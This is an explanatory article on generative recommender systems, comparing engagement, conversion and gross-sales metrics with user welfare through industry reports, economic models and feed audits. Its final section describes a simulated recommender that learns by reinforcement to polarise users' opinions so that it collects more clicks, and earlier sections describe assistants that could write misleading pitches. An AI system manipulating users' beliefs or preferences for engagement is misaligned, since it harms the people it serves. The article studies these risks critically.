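# Personalised persuasion by generative recommender systems: engagement, conversion rates and user welfare

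## What generative recommenders are and what they are built to increase

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show each person, such as products in an online shop, videos on a streaming site or posts in a feed. Catalogues contain millions or sometimes billions of items, but a phone screen has room for only a handful, so the recommender determines much of what people see. In the past few years, companies have started to build these systems around generative models, which produce text, images or other sequences instead of only scoring existing items. In a generative recommender, such a model produces the suggestion, the text or image that presents it, or the item itself.

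Older recommender software mostly just selected items to suggest. A generative recommender can also explain the suggestion, for example by telling a particular shopper why a coat suits them. Operators usually adjust these systems to increase quantities they can count, such as clicks, purchases and minutes of use, which can rise without making the shopper better off.

The field is young. In *EchoTrace*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) counted four studies of recommenders with language models at the leading data-mining and information-retrieval conferences in 2023, 33 in 2024, 40 in 2025 and another 39 by May 2026.

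### Ranking a catalogue

Most large recommenders work in two stages. A retrieval model cuts the catalogue down to a shortlist. A ranking model then predicts how likely the user is to click, watch or buy each shortlisted item, and the system combines these predictions into one score per item and shows the user the highest-scoring items. The ranking model is more accurate because it processes the user's and item's data together, but running it over the whole catalogue would take far too long. *OneMall* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video and shopping platform, where the retrieval model might use a user's latest 100 interactions to select 1,000 candidates.

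The seller supplies a product's title, and whoever uploaded a video supplies its picture. The process itself creates no content, so two people who see the same item will usually see the same description of it.

### What a generative model can do instead

A large language model is a neural network that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. It writes by predicting one token after another. Developers then usually adjust the model by reinforcement learning, in which each output receives a numerical reward and training makes the high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Since nobody can grade millions of outputs by hand, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the grade, and use its scores as the reward. The choice of reward matters a good deal. Kuaishou's *OneRec-V2 Technical Report*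 (2025) found that a reward based mainly on video playing time increased the time people spent in the app more, while a reward model that combined several goals increased likes and other interactions more.

Most industrial papers with "generative recommendation" in the title use the model to produce item identifiers, which is its least visible use. Spotify's podcast recommender GLIDE is an example. D'Amico, De Nadai and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify*, first turn each episode's title and description into a list of numbers that captures its meaning. They assign the episode to the nearest of 256 clusters, subtract the cluster's centre, assign the remainder to one of 256 further clusters, and continue until they have four cluster numbers, for example 13, 65, 188, 7. This code is called a semantic ID, and its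 early numbers tend to mark a broad subject and the later ones a narrower one. Adding 1,024 tokens to the language model's vocabulary lets it write more than four billion codes. The model receives the codes of the listener's recent episodes and an instruction in plain English, then writes the code of an episode to suggest. A lookup table turns the code back into a podcast episode.

The listener sees only an ordinary row of shows. A system that uses semantic IDs is not necessarily generative. Google, Kuaishou and Meta also feed them into conventional ranking models as an additional input, according to the tutorial *IDs That Mean Something* (2026).

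A generative model can also write the explanation or sales pitch for a recommendation. *Toward Holistic Evaluation of Recommender Systems Powered by Generative Models* (Deldjoo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical fashion recommender that offers three winter coats and adds that they match the shopper's navy palette and preference for eco-friendly brands. The same system could offer another shopper the same coats but emphasise warmth or price.

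In a conversation, the model can draw out what a person needs. Someone planning a holiday may first ask for a beach and family activities, then decide a few messages later that being near a historic town matters more. The system would learn this slowly from a click log, if at all. In conversation, it can also detect where the person hesitates and respond.

The most far-reaching use is to create the advertisement or the item itself. *Recommendation with Generative Models* (Deldjoo, He and colleagues, 2024) lists personalised visual advertisements, virtual try-ons and new fashion designs, and describes GeneRec, a research system that makes short videos to suit one viewer. A user who uploads a photograph of a dress and asks for it in red might get the closest match in the catalogue or a generated picture of a red dress that doesn't exist.

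These four uses reach the user's screen. Park and colleagues, who sorted 116 studies by the job the language model does, also found models used behind the scenes to create extra synthetic interaction data for training or to condense a person's history into a written profile. For persuasion, the most important distinction is between identifier models and the rest. An identifier model affects people only through what it selects, but when a model writes the pitch, holds the conversation or makes the advertisement, the operator can also optimise the wording.

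### One request, from question to answer

Amazon's shopping assistant combines several of these uses. Amazon launched it as Rufus in 2024. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) reports that Alexa for Shopping replaced it for US customers in May 2026. Together, two accounts from the company describe roughly the following sequence when a shopper who once mentioned a golden retriever that sheds asks about a Roomba robot vacuum.

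A router sends the question to one of several language models, some bought in and one that Amazon built for shopping. The assistant also uses what its account memory holds about the customer, including the dog. Amazon Science's *The technology behind Amazon’s GenAI-powered shopping assistant, Rufus* explains that before writing, the model retrieves potentially useful catalogue entries, customer reviews, questions and answers from other shoppers, and data from the store's own services. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, and it is meant to base the answer on current documents as well as on what the model learned in training. The model then writes the reply piece by piece, with markup that sets how each element appears, and internal systems fill in the product data. In Amazon's example, the finished answer highlights pet hair as something the Roomba is good at. The shopper can mark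 the answer as liked or disliked, and Amazon uses those marks in reinforcement learning.

A conventional recommender might well have shown the same shopper the same vacuum, since people who buy dog food also buy vacuums, but it could not have written a pitch that opened with the shopper's dog. If the vacuum handles pet hair well, the shopper learns the most useful fact about it in one sentence, but that sentence would read just as well if the vacuum handled pet hair badly.

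### Why persuasion counts as a new risk

Deldjoo and colleagues compare conventional and generative recommenders. A conventional recommender selects items for the user from a fixed catalogue, returns them as a list, and infers the user's satisfaction from clicks and ratings. A generative recommender returns open-ended text or media, tailors tone and style as well as items, and interacts with the user over several turns. It can also recommend things that do not exist. Their example is a "PalmSky Beach Resort" that is not in the database.

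They then divide the risks into old problems that generation makes worse and problems they regard as new. The old problems include bias towards popular items, leaks of private information, and the difficulty of defining an accurate recommendation when the output is free text. The new ones include persuasion, invented items, and explanations that contradict each other. They count persuasion as new because a generative system can talk people into items they would otherwise have ignored, whether or not anyone intended it, and could quietly push products with a high profit margin. The usual ranking metrics would miss this because they only compare the recommended items with the ones people went on to choose, so three coats get the same score whether the paragraph beneath them is honest or misleading.

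The two groups are less distinct than the lists suggest. Putting an item at the top of a page already steers people towards it, and according to the same comparison, researchers had already tried generating explanations with older neural networks. "New" is fair if it means that ranked lists had no real counterpart to writing a separate argument for each person across a whole customer base. The comparison comes from a perspective paper that uses existing literature to give reasons for measuring persuasion, but does not measure how much generated text influences people.

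### What operators count

An impression is one showing of an item to one person. Suppose a shop shows a vacuum cleaner once to each of 10,000 people, and 300 of them click on it and 15 buy it. The click-through rate (CTR) is clicks divided by impressions, here 3%. A conversion is the outcome the seller wants, usually a purchase or a subscription. The conversion rate is 5% if the denominator is the 300 people who clicked and 0.15% if it is the 10,000 who saw the item, so a conversion rate is hard to interpret unless its denominator is given.

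Now suppose a livelier pitch brings in 450 clicks but still 15 purchases. CTR rises by half, to 4.5%, while conversion per click drops to 3.3%, and the shop sells as many vacuum cleaners as before. None of these numbers measures whether the 15 buyers were happy with their purchase.

Engagement is the broader term for measured use of a service, such as clicks, likes, replies, minutes spent and return visits. Shops also track gross merchandise value, the total value of the goods sold through the platform. A sponsored placement is a position that someone has paid for, and the product in it is a sponsored item. Impressions, clicks and purchases are counted the same way for sponsored items, but whoever paid for the placement also has a stake in them.

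Operators run an A/B test to find out whether a new system raises any of these figures. They divide users at random into two groups, give one the new version and the other the old, and compare the results. Because the groups are random, a difference too large to be noise must come from the system. Spotify's trial of GLIDE ran for 21 days, with about 20 million impressions in each group. Spotify added GLIDE's suggestions to its existing pool of candidates, and its usual ranking model ordered them all. Spotify wanted people to find podcasts outside their routine, so D'Amico and colleagues counted plays of shows that a user had heard for less than ten minutes in the previous 28 days. Those plays rose by 5.4% per user, and plays of shows new to the listener rose by 14.3%, with no loss in overall engagement or user satisfaction.

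### Systems in commercial use

YouTube has put a similar model into production. He, Heldt and colleagues (2025), in *PLUM*, adapted a language model from Google's Gemini family to generate the identifiers of videos. They trained it on videos that users had clicked, using a hand-built reward to give some clicks more weight. They compared its suggestions with those of YouTube's best existing retrieval model. For long videos, the CTR was 1.42 times as high, but people watched only 0.72 times as long per view. They also watched a larger fraction of each video, which suggests that the new model was recommending shorter ones. Which model looked better depended on whether it was judged by clicks or by minutes watched per view. In live experiments, adding the new model raised CTR by 0.76% for long videos and 4.96% for Shorts, YouTube's short-video format, and raised a satisfaction measure by 0.06%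 and 0.39% respectively.

Kuaishou has merged retrieval and ranking into a single generative model, OneRec. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) says that nobody has properly defined a good recommendation, and that the platform has hundreds of competing goals. Kuaishou therefore uses a reward model that learns one preference score for each user and video from records of clicks, likes, viewing and other behaviour. By mid-2025 OneRec handled about a quarter of requests on Kuaishou's main app and its Lite version. The report gives gains in time spent of 0.54% on the main app and 1.24% on Lite, which are small percentages of a very large total. The report on OneRec's second version calls time in the app "the most important metric".

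Kuaishou set a simpler target for its shopping service. Zhang and colleagues write that the only goal in e-commerce, unlike in entertainment video, is to increase gross merchandise value. Their system, OneMall, raised it by 14.7% on product listings, 10.3% in short videos and 4.9% in live-streamed sales. OneMall serves more than 400 million people a day.

All of these models choose items without changing the wording. For assistants that also write the sales pitch, the public figures are large but harder to interpret. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 400 million customers used Alexa for Shopping in the year to autumn 2026, and Amazon's chief executive said that in the United States its users' orders are worth 50% more than other customers' orders. Amazon had earlier said that Rufus users were over 60% more likely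 to buy something during the same shopping trip. Both figures compare people who chose to open the assistant with people who did not, and someone who asks detailed questions about a vacuum cleaner was probably already closer to buying one. Amazon also credits Rufus with nearly $12 billion a year in incremental sales, meaning sales that would not have happened otherwise, a figure that Modern Retail (2026) traces to the company's February earnings report. A comparison of users with non-users cannot support that causal claim.

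## User welfare, and when a purchase fails to show it

If Amazon is right that its assistant brings in billions of dollars of extra sales, Amazon benefits. Whether its customers are better off depends on what they bought, what they paid and what they would have done instead. It also depends on what "better off" means, which economists and philosophers disagree about.

### Three standards of welfare

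A hypothetical shopper buys a $200 coat because an assistant described the cloth as recycled. The coat is warm, and over the years she gets $230 worth of use from it. But the cloth is not recycled, and she would have kept her old coat if she had known that.

One standard of welfare is preference satisfaction, which holds that people are better off when they get what they prefer. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) distinguishes several versions, the simplest of which counts whatever preferences people have when they choose. Under that version, a shopper who wanted a coat and bought it is better off. The standard is popular largely because it is convenient. Pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, economists began to treat welfare as the satisfaction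 of preferences, which they could infer from choices.

Another standard is informed preference, meaning what the shopper would want if she had accurate information and thought carefully. The purchase fails this standard. However, it is hard to decide how much information to require. If the standard requires full information, the imagined shopper may be so unlike the real one that her wishes are little guide to what is good for the real one. Fumagalli defends a more modest requirement that can vary with the person and the choice. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* raises a deeper objection, criticising behavioural economists for assuming that a rational agent with stable preferences lies beneath people's errors. A shopper who wants the coat when the text emphasises warmth, but not when it emphasises price, may have no settled preference to uncover.

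Economic models mostly use a third standard, surplus, which is the value received minus the price. Here it is $230 minus $200, a gain of $30. Surplus is measured in dollars and can be added across shoppers, but it depends on what counts as value. The $230 leaves out how much she cared about recycled cloth, and including that could turn the gain into a loss. Analysts also rarely observe the value of a product in use, so they often substitute willingness to pay, the highest price at which someone would still buy. Hers was at least $200 because she believed something false. For judging a recommender, the better figure is the value a shopper would put on the product with accurate information and some experience of it, minus the price. The calculations below use "surplus" in that sense.

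### The case for counting purchases

The conversion rate is a reasonable measure of welfare if people buy what they expect to benefit from, their expectations are roughly right, and the seller's message does not distort those expectations. In that case, if a new recommender leads more people to buy, more people benefit.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman treats people's choices only as evidence of what is good for them. The argument can rest on this view, without assuming that getting what you want is the same as being well off. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out Hausman's conditions for treating choices this way: people have true beliefs about their options, are competent judges of what is good for them, and are choosing with their own good in mind.

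Purchases are at least better evidence of user welfare than clicks, because a buyer gives up money rather than a second or two of time. *Clicks Versus Conversion* (Weiss, Rosenbach and Eggenberger, 2025) reports an A/B test at the Swiss retailer Digitec Galaxus that compared a recommender trained to predict clicks with one trained to predict orders. Training on orders raised the value of goods sold more than five times as much as training on clicks did, but this result doesn't show whether the buyers gained.

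### Testing the premises

People do not always buy for their own benefit. Hersch's examples are a smoker who rightly judges that smoking is bad for her but continues out of weakness of will, and a hungry person who gives a sandwich to someone hungrier. Of these two motives, only weakness of will is a problem in selling, because a seller can learn when it occurs. Duke University economist Ali Makhdoumi notes in Duke Fuqua's *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers* that platforms can predict what drives impulse buying and may use it for gain.

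Shoppers' expectations also go wrong in predictable directions. A shopper might overlook a fee that appears at checkout, or assume that her excitement about a gadget will last. *Steering Fallible Consumers* (Heidhues, Köster and Kőszegi, 2023) says that a consumer "buys reasonably" if the products she buys when shown a random selection are on average worth having. If hidden costs are large enough, she doesn't buy reasonably.

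A better recommender can leave such a consumer worse off. Suppose an assistant offers her one product and learns to leave out products she would refuse. Refusing a product did her no harm, but the assistant now replaces it with one she will buy, and her purchases harm her on average. In Heidhues and colleagues' numerical example, her welfare is lowest when the filter has just removed everything she would refuse and her probability of buying reaches 100%. A much stricter filter, which keeps only products she rates very highly, helps her as long as prices stay fixed, because many of those products really are good.

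An extra sale may do no good even when buyers' expectations are right on average. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) models fully rational buyers and a firm that knows whom its product suits. Some buyers are picky and value the product at, say, $110 if it suits them and $30 if it doesn't, but they cannot tell in advance whether it will. Others are flexible and value it at $90 regardless. The product costs $75 to make, and the firm charges everyone $90.

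If the firm recommends the product only to picky buyers whom it suits, each of them gains $20. If it also recommends the product to one badly matched buyer for every three well-matched ones, the average value to these four is $90, the same as the price, so a rational picky buyer who receives the recommendation has no reason to refuse. The badly matched buyer loses $60 and the firm makes another $15. Sales to picky buyers rise by a third, but their total surplus falls from $60 to zero, even though their expectations were correct on average. The firm could instead recommend honestly and charge picky buyers $110, but then it would lose the flexible buyers or have to serve them through a less convenient channel. Inflating its recommendations is more profitable when picky buyers are a small enough share of the market.

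When a recommender writes the seller's message, the most doubtful premise is that the message leaves expectations undistorted. Heidhues and colleagues treat a shopper's impression of a product as its true value to her plus a mistake. A recommender can raise that impression by finding products that are worth more to her ("value-based steering") or products she overrates ("mistake-based steering"), and both increase sales.

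Heidhues and colleagues argue that many commercial experiments can only uncover consumers' mistakes. Microsoft's search engine Bing raised its annual revenue by more than $100 million by moving some of an advertisement's text into its title. The product and the information about it stayed the same, so on their account the test showed only how presentation affects people's errors. The argument is strong for a moved line of text but weaker for a written pitch, which can add information. A sentence saying that a vacuum copes with pet hair may correct a dog owner's mistake, if it is true. Some people also buy too little of a product that would help them. Heidhues and colleagues suggest life insurance as an example, where a more appealing policy could leave people better off even though it is no better than a plain one.

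### What good recommendations are worth

Recommendations can still benefit users overall. Looking through a catalogue takes time, and most people give up early. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence recommendations*, simulated shoppers who could either inspect products in random order, losing some utility with each inspection, or start from a product that an algorithm had chosen. The algorithm raised their expected utility by up to 6%, because they searched less and found products they would otherwise have missed.

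Sellers in the same simulation responded by raising prices by up to 16%. Giving the algorithm more data helped shoppers at first, but past a certain point the higher prices outweighed the better matches. Calvano and colleagues also simulated a rule requiring the platform to show everyone the same recommendations. Prices fell, but matches got so much worse that consumers were worse off overall, which is a reasonable argument against simply banning personalisation.

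*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues estimated that personalised rankings gave consumers substantially more surplus than a list of bestsellers, though some gained much more than others. Such estimates normally infer value from what people chose, so they can do little to show whether choices reflect value. The time saved on searching does not depend on that inference. Heidhues and colleagues accept that easier search can benefit people whatever the recommender exploits, especially when they began the search themselves or are buying something they have bought before.

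### More sales, less surplus

An invented example shows how far conversion and welfare can diverge. A shop sells two products, A and B, to 1,000 shoppers. Each sale of A gives the buyer a surplus of $20, and each sale of B leaves the buyer $15 worse off. The platform earns a commission of $4 on A and $10 on B. The table compares a neutral assistant with three others that each make 50% more sales.

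| Assistant | Sales of A | Sales of B | Conversion per shopper | User surplus | Platform income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80 | 20 | 10% | +$1,300 | $520 |
| Persuasive | 60 | 90 | 15% | −$150 | $1,140 |
| Sells more of B only | 80 | 70 | 15% | +$550 | $1,020 |
| Better at matching | 120 | 30 | 15% | +$1,950 | $780 |

The persuasive assistant raises conversion by half and turns users' gain of $1,300 into a loss of $150. Of that $1,450 drop, $1,050 comes from 70 extra sales of B and $400 from 20 lost sales of A. Platform income more than doubles, so this assistant would win an A/B test that tracked conversion and commission.

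The harm is harder to detect when the assistant only adds sales of B. Its users still gain in total, so a survey asking whether people were glad they used the shop might well give positive results, even though every sale the assistant added did harm. Judging a change to a recommender requires knowing the value of the purchases it adds and displaces, which an average over all purchases can hide.

The matching assistant is the optimist's case, and it also has a 15% conversion rate. The rate therefore does not show whether a system makes users $650 better off or $1,450 worse off. The platform prefers the persuasive assistant to the matching one only because the commission on B is higher. With a flat $4 commission on every sale, it would earn $600 from either, compared with $400 from the neutral assistant, and would have no financial reason to prefer one over the other.

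### Glossy products

The example assumes that shoppers keep buying product B, though one would expect them to learn. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of why they might learn too slowly and when a platform would take advantage.

In the model, a platform repeatedly offers a user one of several products at a price it chooses. Each product is either good or bad. A user who buys a bad product eventually gets bad news that reveals its quality, while good products never produce bad news. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning that something about them hides the bad news for a while. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of mobile games such as *Candy Crush*, which attract players with polished graphics and easy early wins before the requests for money begin. Gloss wears off at a random time, and the model's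 results depend mostly on how long it lasts on average.

In a numerical example, a good product is worth $1 a day to the user and a bad one is worth nothing. Half of all products are good, a quarter are bad and glossy, and a quarter are bad without gloss. The user knows these proportions but not which product is which. She will pay up to 50 cents a day for a new product, and the platform charges that much because, in the model, it always sets the price in dollars equal to the probability she currently assigns to the product being good.

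As days pass without bad news, she grows more confident. She can gradually rule out a bad product without gloss, which would probably have disappointed her by now, but she cannot rule out a glossy one. If gloss lasts for ever, her belief after *t* days is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25e^(−γt)),

where γ is the rate at which bad news arrives from a bad product without gloss. The belief climbs from 0.50 towards 0.67, and the price climbs with it.

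Before the platform has AI, it has only the information the user has. It offers the product she thinks is most likely to be good, and switches to another when bad news about it arrives. She sometimes overpays and sometimes gets a bargain, but her beliefs are right on average, so she breaks even.

With AI, the platform can use the purchases, page visits and reviews of similar people to estimate which products have strong short-term appeal for this kind of user. Acemoglu and colleagues simplify by assuming it can identify the initially glossy products perfectly. The platform still cannot see quality directly, but it can infer that a glossy product is certainly bad and that a product without gloss now has a two-thirds chance of being good. The user does not realise that the platform has this information, so she learns nothing from what it chooses to offer.

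Suppose the platform has one product of each kind. If gloss wears off quickly, the glossy product will soon disappoint the user and the price will drop to zero, so the platform does better by starting with the other product. The user then pays 50 cents for something worth 67 cents on average. In this case the platform's information helps both sides, and the model supports the technology industry's usual claim that more data means better recommendations.

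If gloss lasts a long time, the calculation reverses. The product without gloss has a one-in-three chance of being bad, and if it is, bad news could end sales at any time. The glossy product carries no such risk in the near future. The platform therefore offers the glossy product, which it knows to be worthless, and the user pays 50 cents a day for it, then more. The platform may do this even when she initially thinks somewhat less of the glossy product, because it knows her opinion will improve. Its profits rise in both cases, so an outsider cannot tell from them which case applies.

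A larger catalogue can leave the user worse off, because the platform picks the product and has more chances to find one that will mislead her. With the proportions above, the chance that at least one product is glossy is 44% when the platform has two products and 94% when it has ten. In ordinary theories of choice, extra options cannot hurt a consumer, because she can always ignore them. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a larger catalogue does hurt the user when gloss lasts long, the catalogue is already large enough, and she has similar initial beliefs about all the products.

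The result depends heavily on the user not understanding what the platform knows. If she did, she could treat any offer other than her own favourite as a warning, and Acemoglu and colleagues show that the platform would then be unable to use its information at all. Real shoppers are presumably somewhere between naive and fully aware. The model also has a single platform, with no competitor to expose a bad product, and the user never directly observes how much value she is getting. It does not estimate how long gloss lasts for real products such as coats or phones, so it does not show which case is more common. The long-lasting case seems more plausible for products whose quality is hard to judge even after use, such as supplements or investment funds, than for products with obvious faults, such as shoes that pinch.

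In this model, gloss is a property of the product, which the platform can detect but not create. A generative recommender could plausibly add gloss, for instance by writing a pitch that makes the buyer more likely to overlook a fault. That would give the platform another way to mislead buyers, beyond those that Acemoglu and colleagues analyse.

### Training on value and price

Purchases are flawed evidence of welfare, so a natural response is to model them more carefully. Heymann, Vasile and Rohde (2022), who worked at the advertising company Criteo, argue in *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems* that recommenders treat purchases too much like clicks. A high price discourages buying but not clicking. A person can click on six phones but will probably buy only one, so the phones compete. And many purchases would happen whatever the system recommended, whereas clicks depend much more on what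 it shows.

A standard click model gives each item its own separate probability. Heymann and colleagues instead model one decision among all the items the shopper knows about, plus the option of buying nothing. Each item scores the shopper's willingness to pay minus the price, and buying nothing scores zero. The probability of choosing an item is proportional to

exp((willingness to pay − price) / κ),

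where κ sets how much chance enters the decision. Suppose that a shopper would pay up to $500 for one phone, which costs $450, and up to $400 for another, which costs $300. The scores are 50 and 100. With κ at 50, she buys the expensive phone 24% of the time, the cheaper one 67% of the time, and nothing 9% of the time. A click model might well favour the expensive phone, since looking at it is free.

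The system estimates willingness to pay from past purchases and the prices at the time. It then recommends the items that would most improve the outcome if the shopper knew about them. Heymann and colleagues tested the method on simulated shoppers because real sales records do not contain people's true willingness to pay. In one simulated market with 1,000 shoppers and 100 products, its welfare score was 11.7 per shopper, against 7.0 for a model that treated each purchase as an independent event, like a click.

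"Welfare" in that result means the buyer's surplus plus the seller's revenue. The price cancels out because the buyer pays what the seller receives, so the sum equals the buyer's willingness to pay. This is a sensible measure of the total gains from trade if production costs are ignored, but it doesn't measure user welfare. Heymann and colleagues also simulated an ideal system that knew every shopper's true preferences. When it ranked products for the buyer's benefit, buyers' surplus was 14.3 and sellers' revenue was 6.3. When it ranked them for the combined total, surplus fell by about a fifth, to 11.3, and revenue rose to 10.2.

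The method also assumes that shoppers judge value correctly. Suppose product B from the earlier example costs $100 and is worth $85 to its buyers. If the assistant talks a shopper into buying it, she looks in the sales records like someone who values it at $100 or more. The system would count her purchase as a gain and learn to recommend B to people like her.

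## Engagement over time: habit, return visits and changed preferences

Much of what recommenders supply is free to the user, so operators judge it by minutes of use, messages and return visits instead of purchases. These measures are even harder to interpret than purchases.

The length of a session doesn't show whether it helped the user. Suppose a person spends forty minutes asking a shopping assistant about vacuum cleaners. She may have found the comparison useful, she may have meant to stop after ten minutes but kept answering the assistant's follow-up questions, or she may have had to ask the same thing four times because the assistant misunderstood her. In the last case, a better assistant would have made the session shorter, but an operator that rewarded length would count that improvement as a loss. Return visits are also ambiguous, since people may come back because the assistant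 helped them or because it didn't solve their problem.

### A user in two minds

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show that engagement can mislead even a platform whose only goal is its users' happiness. The paper compares the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

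In the model, a user looks through a stream of items such as posts or videos, and two systems share control of her decisions. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. "System 2" thinks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's real ones. While she is still interested, each item is worth *v* to system 2 on average. After each item, she still wants more with probability *q*. With probability *p*, the item triggers system 1 and she moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. Each item also takes up time that would be worth *W* to her if she spent it on something else.

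A session then has two phases. In the first she wants to be there, and each item brings her a net gain of *v* − *W*. In the second she has had enough but carries on for as long as items keep triggering system 1, gaining nothing and losing *W* each time. Adding the phases gives

expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

System 2 can foresee the second phase. If the expected utility is negative, she doesn't open the app at all.

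The table works this out for *W* = 1, *v* = 2 and *q* = 0.8.

| Moreishness (p) | Items she wants | Items after she has had enough | Total items | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.85 | stays away | stays away | 0 | 0 |

Raising *p* from 0 to 0.8 nearly doubles her use and removes four-fifths of her benefit. Her use peaks at ten items, when *p* is five-sixths and she gains nothing from the visit. If *p* rises any further, she quits, so the platform sees engagement grow steadily until a heavy user suddenly leaves.

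The platform could also have reached nine items by holding her interest for longer, with *p* at 0 and *q* at 8/9. Her utility would then be 9 instead of 1, but her average session would be just as long.

More moreish content may also be more enjoyable, so it is not always worse for the user. Suppose that *v* in the example rises by 0.8 for each unit of *p*. Utility then rises from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, before falling to zero at about 0.9. A platform that judged each change by session length would keep raising *p* past the point where utility is highest.

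In this model only system 2 decides whether to open the app, so return visits are better evidence of welfare than session length. They still show only that a visit is worth more than nothing, since a user who gains 1 from a visit returns as readily as a user who gains 5. Real people also open apps out of habit or because of a notification, which the model leaves out. It also omits addiction, in which past use changes the value of later use. The model is also open to an objection that economists raised against the idea of an "inner rational agent". The same person may plan to watch fewer videos on one evening and enjoy watching them on another, and neither preference is clearly the real one.

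### What Twitter users said they wanted

Researchers can compare engagement with what users say they want by asking them about each item. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this on Twitter in February 2023. Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted whether a user would, for example, reply to a tweet, retweet it or linger on it for two minutes. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users. For comparison, they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that each user followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked users how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

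Milli and colleagues report the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings vary within the chronological feed. Users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 SD, but rated its political tweets 0.18 SD lower than those in the chronological feed. The algorithm's selection contained more anger (0.47 SD overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24 SD). It also made readers feel worse about that side, by 0.17 SD.

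In Twitter's own earlier experiments, the engagement-based feed made people spend more time on the service. The audit therefore suggests that the extra time came with only a very small increase in how much people wanted the tweets they saw, and with a decrease for political tweets. It does not support the stronger claim that ranking by engagement gives people a feed they dislike.

The researchers also re-ranked each person's tweets, about twenty of them, by that person's stated preferences. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it removed tweets by the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preference might therefore make people more comfortable without making them better informed. The result could differ with a larger pool of tweets, since the engagement algorithm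 had chosen half of this one. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the audit captured their feeds at a single moment.

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared people's broader values with their feeds on X (formerly Twitter), collected from 715 American users in autumn 2024. A language model labelled the values that each post expressed, such as tradition or caring. The posts available from accounts that people followed tended to match their own values (average correlation 0.30), but the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts were slightly negatively correlated with theirs (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

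Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue, and X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A user who argues with a post may then get more posts like it. The data fit this explanation, but nobody has yet tested it by changing the weights.

### Rewards that span many visits

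Both the model and the audits treat the user's preferences as fixed. But a recommender can change those preferences, and one that is rewarded over many visits may receive more reward by doing so.

Suppose a reader clicks on 40% of the left-wing articles she sees and 10% of the right-wing ones, and the system has thirty recommendations to make. If it shows her only left-wing articles, it gets 12 clicks on average. Suppose also that seeing eight right-wing articles would annoy her so much that she would then click on 75% of left-wing ones. Showing those eight first would get 0.8 clicks on average, and 22 left-wing articles after them would get 16.5, for a total of 17.3. A system trained to maximise the chance of the next click would show only left-wing articles, while one trained to maximise total clicks would do better by making her angry first. Nobody has to intend this, because reinforcement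 learning favours whatever sequence of recommendations raises the total.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe the general incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call the result "user tampering" and define it with a causal diagram. One path runs from a recommendation to a click to a reward, as the designer intended. Another runs from a recommendation to the user's hidden opinions, then to her later clicks, and then to a reward. The system can learn to tamper if the second path exists and changing her opinions raises the expected reward. It does tamper if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations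 had no effect on opinions.

To test whether this would happen, Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender on five simulated users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. They used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action. The system made thirty recommendations to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half mostly left-wing ones. It learned the reverse pattern for right-wing users. With the centrist, whose opinions it could not move, it followed existing tastes. The same three stages appeared with simulated users that were not used in training.

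The simulation shows that an ordinary learning method can find such a strategy when one exists. It is not evidence that one exists for real readers, because the programmers wrote the polarising effect into the simulated users, based on studies in which exposure to opposing views had hardened people's opinions. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever source had done best, earned a similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find the result more worrying for this reason, since the system kept learning to tamper when it could have done about as well without tampering. One could also conclude that tampering added little reward, even in a simulation built to allow it.

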